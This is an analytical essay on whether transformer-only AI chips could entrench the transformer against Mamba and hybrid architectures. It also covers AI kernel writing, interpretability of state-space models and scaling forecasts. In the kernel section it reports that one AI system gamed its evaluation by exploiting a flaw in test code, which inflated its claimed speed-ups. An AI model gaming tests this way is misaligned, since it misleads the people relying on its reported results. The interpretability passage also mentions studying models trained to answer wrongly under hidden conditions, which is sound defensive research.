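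Despite this advantage, Mamba suits existing chips poorly. *Mambalaya* (Odemuyiwa, Owens and colleagues, 2026) finds that seven of the 24 operations in a Mamba layer resemble matrix multiplication, compared with six of the eight in a transformer layer. If a chip ran Mamba's operations one by one, 99% of its memory traffic would be results written by one operation and read back by another. Keeping all of these results on the chip would speed up prefill 5.8-fold and decode 3.8-fold. Running the operations one by one is a harsh baseline, since Mamba's own GPU code already merges some of them. Still, much of Mamba's handicap seems to come from a poor match between algorithm and hardware, as in Hooker's account of capsule networks.

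### Rebuilding Mamba for the GPU

The original Mamba, invented by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, did its central calculation outside the GPU's matrix units. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second in those units but only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations outside them. In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, which changes the algorithm so that most of the calculation runs in the matrix units.

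Writing out the recurrence makes this possible. The output at token *t* is a sum over all earlier tokens *s*, in which each input *x*ₛ has the weight *c*ₜ*b*ₛ times the product of all the factors *a* between *s* and *t*. This sum has the form of attention, with *c* as the query, *b* as the key and *x* as the value, except that a decay factor replaces attention's usual normalization. A chip can calculate the weights for a block of tokens as one matrix and multiply it by the inputs. It then carries only the state from one block to the next, so the total computation still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

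Mamba let each number in the state fade at its own rate, which prevents the decay from being factored out in this way. Mamba-2 uses a single rate for each group of channels, which makes the model less flexible but suits the GPU better. Dao and Gu reported that the new core layer ran two to eight times faster, which let them enlarge the state from 16 numbers per channel to 128 or more.

The matrix form helps in training and prefill, when many tokens are available at once, but not in decode, when a chip reads the whole state to process a single token. Mamba-3, which Gu, Dao and colleagues presented in 2026, addresses this by feeding several inputs into the state at each step and reading several outputs from it. This raises the arithmetic up to fourfold for the same amount of state data, but each token takes about as long as before because memory speed is what limits decode. Mamba-3 also uses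 a more accurate update rule and lets the state rotate as well as fade, which helps with tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. In tests with 1.5 billion weights, it predicted text as accurately as Mamba-2 while using a state half the size.

### What a fixed state loses

An SSM has to compress a text before receiving the question about it. In the 2024 paper *Repeat After Me*, Samy Jelassi and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving pretrained models a list of names and telephone numbers and asking for one of the numbers. Once the list was long enough, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

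They also proved that a model with a fixed state cannot copy arbitrarily long texts, because a state of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ texts. This limit is too loose to explain the telephone result. The 0.34 GB state in the example above has about 2.7 billion bits, enough in principle for more than 150 million tokens. The models fail at much shorter lengths, so the difficulty probably lies in how they learn to use the state. Larger states or better update rules may reduce it.

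Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia made a fairer comparison in 2024 by training models with 8 billion weights on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure SSMs matched the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on the telephone test and on multiple-choice exams with worked examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 of the team's standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, likewise concludes from earlier hybrids that a small amount of attention makes up for much of what pure SSMs lack.

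### The architectures of 2025 and 2026

Several large open models now follow this recipe. Most use relatives of Mamba that developers call linear attention, such as Gated DeltaNet in Alibaba's Qwen models and Kimi Delta Attention in Moonshot's. These layers also keep a fixed-size state. Before storing a new value under a key, they subtract the value the state already returns for that key, so new information overwrites old information instead of just adding to it.

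| Model | Weights, total and active | Layers that relate tokens to one another |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 69 linear attention, 24 full attention |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 397 billion, 17 billion | three linear attention for each full attention |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion, 3.5 billion | 23 Mamba-2, 6 full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | compressed attention |
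| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion, 10 billion | full attention |

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the repeating pattern in Qwen3.5. Moonshot had tested different ratios of linear to attention layers in an earlier model, Kimi Linear. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that three linear layers per attention layer worked best for a fixed amount of computation, though equal numbers came close. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the median share of full-attention layers among seven hybrids from 2026 is one quarter. The seven are not independent evidence of convergence, since K3 repeats the layout of Kimi Linear at 58 times the size.

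A chip that runs only transformers could not run K3 or pure Mamba. A quarter of K3's 93 layers use attention, but every token has to pass through all of them. If Etched had shipped Sohu as announced, its customers could not have used it to run the largest open model of July 2026. That alone makes the company's later support for Mamba commercially sensible.

Hybrids also need new software. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can keep the KV cache for that text and reuse any part of it. A linear layer has only the state at the point where it stopped, so the server must save copies of the state at useful points along the way. Kimi acknowledged that this posed "new challenges for conventional prefix caching" and contributed code to handle it to vLLM, a widely used inference library. Kimi reports that over 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache, and it charges a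 tenth of the normal price for cached input.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its 2025 model M1, but returned to full attention throughout in M2, released that October. The company said that its hybrids had seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, and that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. It also cited immature software for caching and for storing the state at low precision. The missing software is the kind of handicap Hooker described, and Moonshot has since supplied some of it. The weakness in reasoning is a shortcoming of the architecture itself, though K3's results suggest that it does not affect all hybrids equally.

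DeepSeek kept attention but made it more efficient. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, then read only the merged entries that a small scoring network selects. Other layers merge many more tokens and read all the resulting entries. At one million tokens, V4's KV cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, and about 2% of the size it would be if the model stored keys and values in Llama 3's format. According to *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), the later DeepSeek-V4.1 also shares cached data between layers. Transformers can therefore achieve much of the memory saving that SSMs offer.

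A chip designed for the transformers of 2024 might not be able to run DeepSeek-V4, even though its makers describe it as a transformer. Etched's two examples of the changes it expected were a different activation function and a different way of encoding position. DeepSeek-V4 selects cache entries as it runs, and it alternately rescales the rows and columns of a small matrix up to 20 times to keep signals stable between layers. Neither operation is ordinary matrix multiplication. DeepSeek's engineers are also adapting the model's design to hardware. They propose replacing the common activation function SwiGLU, one of Etched's two examples, with one that needs no exponentials or divisions, because those operations delay the matrix units.

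All of these are open models. By Kimi's own account, K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies that make the leading closed models mostly do not disclose their architectures, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether the best models are standard transformers, hybrids or something else.

### The Rush and Frankle wager

That secrecy complicates a bet between two machine-learning researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle. A Manifold forecasting market on the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, reproduces its terms. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush wins otherwise.

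The proposition does not define "Transformer-like". An MoE model with full attention surely qualifies, and DeepSeek-V4 should too. K3 is harder to classify. It stacks alternating layers as a transformer does and relies on attention for exact recall, but recurrent layers replace three quarters of its attention layers. If K3 counts because of its general layout, a pure Mamba model with feed-forward layers might count as well, and Rush could then hardly win.

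Manifold's traders put Frankle's chances at 64% in April 2026. In February 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus had given 90% on a similar question. The spread of hybrids in the intervening year might explain Manifold's lower figure. The difference in wording does not, because the Metaculus question is stricter, covering only transformers and not transformer-like models. Rush would clearly win only if a model without attention led most benchmarks, and every model in the table above still uses some attention.

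## Whether chips entrench the transformer, and what follows for research and forecasts

A specialized chip can make the transformer cheaper without locking the field into it. Lock-in means that switching to a rival architecture costs more than its advantages return, even if it is better. Specialized chips would produce it only if four conditions held at once:

- The chips run transformers far more cheaply than GPUs do.
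- They cannot run rival architectures, or they run them badly.
- They handle a large share of all inference.
- Labs choose architectures largely by what they cost to serve.

Suppose generating a certain amount of text with a transformer costs $10 on GPUs and $1 on a transformer chip. A rival architecture that is three times as efficient on GPUs would cost $3.33. It is the better design on equal hardware, but it still costs about 3.3 times as much as the transformer on its specialized chip. To be cheaper, the rival would have to be more than ten times as efficient as the transformer on GPUs.

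The share of inference that the chips handle matters because a lab may not get enough of them for all its traffic. Its average cost with transformers is then between $1 and $10, and drops below the rival's $3.33 only when the chips handle more than about 74% of the text. Below that share, moving everything to the rival would save money.

The rival's handicap also disappears once somebody builds a chip for it. If that chip brought the same tenfold saving, the text would cost $0.33. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on inference with transformer chips could then save $6.7 billion a year, while developing the chip would cost at most $100 million by Etched's estimate. On these numbers, transformer chips would delay a better architecture by the two to three years that Hooker allows for chip development, rather than block it permanently. The delay could last much longer if nobody knew that the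 rival was worth building a chip for.

### The conditions in 2026

Etched has published no measurements, so the size of the speed advantage is unknown. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) credits Google's first TPU with a large gain, 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks, but the GPUs of that time had no matrix units. Nvidia began adding them in 2017, so a new chip has to beat GPUs that already have much of what made the TPU fast.

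Etched says its racks run non-transformer models, so they do not clearly meet the condition that the hardware exclude rival architectures. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to avoid excluding them. Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warns that new attention mechanisms could soon make hardware for older transformers obsolete, and recommends chips that stay programmable after manufacture.

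The share of inference on transformer chips is tiny. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put GPUs at roughly 80% of revenue from AI chips. This figure is an imperfect guide to inference because it includes chips for training and may miss those that companies make for their own use. Still, Etched's $1 billion in contracts equals only about 0.25% of the more than $400 billion that the five largest technology companies spent on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. In July 2026 Etched said that it had started fabricating "hundreds of millions of dollars worth" of clusters.

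The evidence that serving costs shape architectures is much stronger. In early transformers, every attention head stored its own keys and values in the KV cache. Later designs shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among groups of heads, with a small loss of quality. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 68.7 GB in Llama 2 7B and 17.2 GB in the slightly larger Llama 3 8B. They call the sequence of attention designs "a hardware-driven trajectory". Labs also train models for far longer than would be efficient if training were the only expense, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts this overtraining at up to 100-fold for frontier models.

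Even so, cost does not settle the matter, since MiniMax went back to full attention partly for the sake of better reasoning.

GPUs and TPUs, which run most AI workloads today, constrain the choice of architecture less than a transformer-only chip would, but they affect far more of the field. They are most efficient at large matrix multiplications, which mixture-of-experts models and Mamba-2 can also use. But researchers run their experiments on these chips, so an idea that fits them badly, such as capsule networks, is slow from the first trial.

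### Deployment and exploration

Sohu was not meant to train models, so it would not have changed the cost of experiments on GPUs, but it would have reduced the reward for a successful experiment. In the example above, a lab without transformer chips that finds the rival architecture cuts its inference bill by two thirds, while a lab that already has enough of those chips saves nothing until it can get a chip for the rival.

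Training uses inference as well as deployment does. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing is inference. A chip that made transformer inference ten times cheaper would therefore let labs give transformers more of this training for the same money, and a rival architecture would have to compete with a transformer that was better as well as cheaper to run.

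Small experiments may also miss a good rival to the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that researchers commonly used for language before 2017, in models of up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. An early transformer's advantage was 352-fold when extrapolated to a large training run of 2023.

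A researcher who had tested only the smallest models would have seen a useful improvement but no sign of a revolutionary one. Some architectures might even do worse than the transformer at small scale and better at large scale. Identifying them takes expensive training runs, and a lab has less reason to pay for those runs if its chips' advantage on transformers would cancel out a threefold gain from a new architecture.

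### Taalas and the single-model chip

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has taken specialization much further than Etched. Its first chip, presented in February 2026, has the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, so it does not have to fetch them from memory for every token. This removes a large part of the decode bottleneck. The company reported about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, roughly ten times as fast as the best alternatives.

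Taalas stored the model's weights at three or six bits each to fit them on the chip, and acknowledged that this reduced quality. Customers can add small fine-tuned adapters but cannot load another model. Kimi K3 would need 350 chips at 8 billion weights per chip.

A chip built for a single model, like those from Taalas, might lock in an architecture less than Sohu would have. Taalas says it can produce a chip for a new model in two months because it changes only two layers of the design. Its customers have to buy new chips for every new model, so if the method also works for other architectures, they lose little by switching. By contrast, the owner of a transformer chip that should last five years has a reason to stay with transformers for that long.

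### AI-written kernels

The software that Mince and colleagues found missing is often a kernel, a low-level program that carries out an operation on a particular chip. AI systems have become good at writing kernels.

AI models have quickly become better at writing GPU kernels, as measured by KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from researchers at Stanford. In early 2025 the best models matched the speed of PyTorch's standard code on fewer than 20% of the tasks. In February 2026 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University presented CUDA Agent, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels for Nvidia GPUs. It beat PyTorch's optimizing compiler on more than 90% of the tasks.

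Meta's KernelEvolve, from December 2025, is more directly relevant to lock-in because it also writes code for chips that few outside programmers use. Meta reported that the system produced correct code for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three platforms, including Meta's own chips, and cut development time from weeks to hours.

Such scores need checking. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI had to correct its claims of large speed-ups because its system had exploited a flaw in the test code. KernelBench also consists mostly of familiar operations, so its scores are weaker evidence of how well a system would write a kernel for an architecture that nobody has used before. Etched is interested in the same technique. In July it was recruiting people to build training environments for "recursive kernel generation", and in August it listed "self-improving kernel agents" among its future challenges,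 but it has reported no results.

These systems will speed up transformers too, but unusual architectures probably gain more, since expert programmers have spent years optimizing attention and almost no time on the alternatives. This reduces the software part of the hardware lottery but not the hardware part, because a kernel cannot add circuits that a chip lacks.

### Interpretability beyond the transformer

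A stable architecture helps some kinds of research. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, have developed their methods mostly on transformers. If the field moved to state-space models, safety researchers might lose tools that took years to build.

The transfer studies are fairly encouraging. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried three methods on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. They steered a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations, read its developing prediction from the middle layers, and looked for correct answers inside models they had trained to give wrong ones under certain conditions. The methods mostly worked, and they could also steer a model through its fixed-size state.

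Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau looked for facts in Mamba the same year. They disrupted the model's processing of a name, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The activations that did so were in similar places to those in transformers, and the team could edit individual facts there. Tracing how information moves between tokens was harder. In a transformer, a researcher can block one token's attention to another, but Mamba mixes earlier tokens into a single state, so the team could only approximate that block.

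Junxuan Wang and colleagues found that most of the features they extracted from a Mamba model had close counterparts in a transformer. The circuits that use these features differed slightly, because Mamba tends to write information about a token into its state one position late. A tool built for the transformer's timing would therefore read the wrong position.

These studies used models with at most a few billion weights, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a hybrid the size of K3. Methods that depend on attention would need rebuilding, but the rest still seem to be of some use when the architecture changes.

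### Would a fixed architecture make progress predictable?

A scaling law for training usually has the form

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the model's loss, *C* the computation used in training, and *E* the loss that no amount of computation removes. Labs estimate *A* and *α* from small runs and extrapolate to large ones. A better method that lowers only *A* saves the same fraction of computation at every size. One that raises *α* saves more as models grow, and extrapolations from the old method go badly wrong. If chips kept everyone on transformers, forecasters would have one less source of such surprises.

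Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence for this argument. They found that *α* was nearly the same for a modern transformer and one with several changes made since 2017 reversed, but differed between the transformer and the LSTM. They estimated that the 2012–2023 changes they considered together made training 3,360 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6.

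So forecasts may well be safer when limited to one architecture, but they then rule out the kind of change that brought the largest gain. The 352 figure is uncertain because it comes from tiny models, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data.

Their results make the usual figures for algorithmic progress harder to interpret. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against a dense transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters less inside AI companies, because he guesses that they compare new methods with recent ones every few months.

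Patel and Han separated the effect of data from that of models. They trained combinations of public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations of training, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The second figure does not measure architecture alone, because a recipe also includes the optimizer and other settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, both transformers. Since data contributed more than recipes, most of the gain would have arrived even if the architecture had not changed at all. Patel and Han caution that clean data may matter less to large models, and that the main value of many architectural changes was to make larger training runs possible.

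Estimates from finished commercial models cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effects of data and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It then modelled capability as *k* · log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training computation and *b* covers everything else, including architecture, data and training methods. It estimated that the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to 50-fold. The value of *k* came from three generations of Llama, all transformers, and might differ for another architecture.

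Ho and colleagues also tested the trend's predictions. A straight line through the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. In the same months, labs were using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, neither of which requires a new architecture. The timing does not show which of the two mattered more.

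A larger surprise came in 2026, this time in loss itself. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the old rate gives a drop of less than 0.02, and the new rate gives about 0.12. If the scaling law stays the same and computation grows steadily, the fall should slow down.

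More computation, better data or better training could each have bent the curve, and so could a change of architecture, since OpenAI has not said whether these models share one. gw, a commenter on LessWrong, suspects in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two years of ordinary research reached OpenAI's models all at once, after a period in which the company had failed to scale up pretraining. The bend would then be a delayed catch-up and not a new trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artifact of measurement, but doubts it. gw's explanation seems more likely than a measurement artifact, though it rests partly on guesses about which model is which.

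Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much of a model's ability unexplained. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his post compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the post, gives the figures:

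| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart, while GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. Post-training can evidently outweigh a real difference in pretraining. A chip that held the architecture fixed would not prevent this, and it might encourage more post-training by making inference cheaper.

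A change in how models generate text could make their pretraining losses hard to compare. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists text diffusion as one choice that could make a model's pretraining loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. Diffusion language models can be transformers, so this problem could arise even on a chip that runs only transformers.
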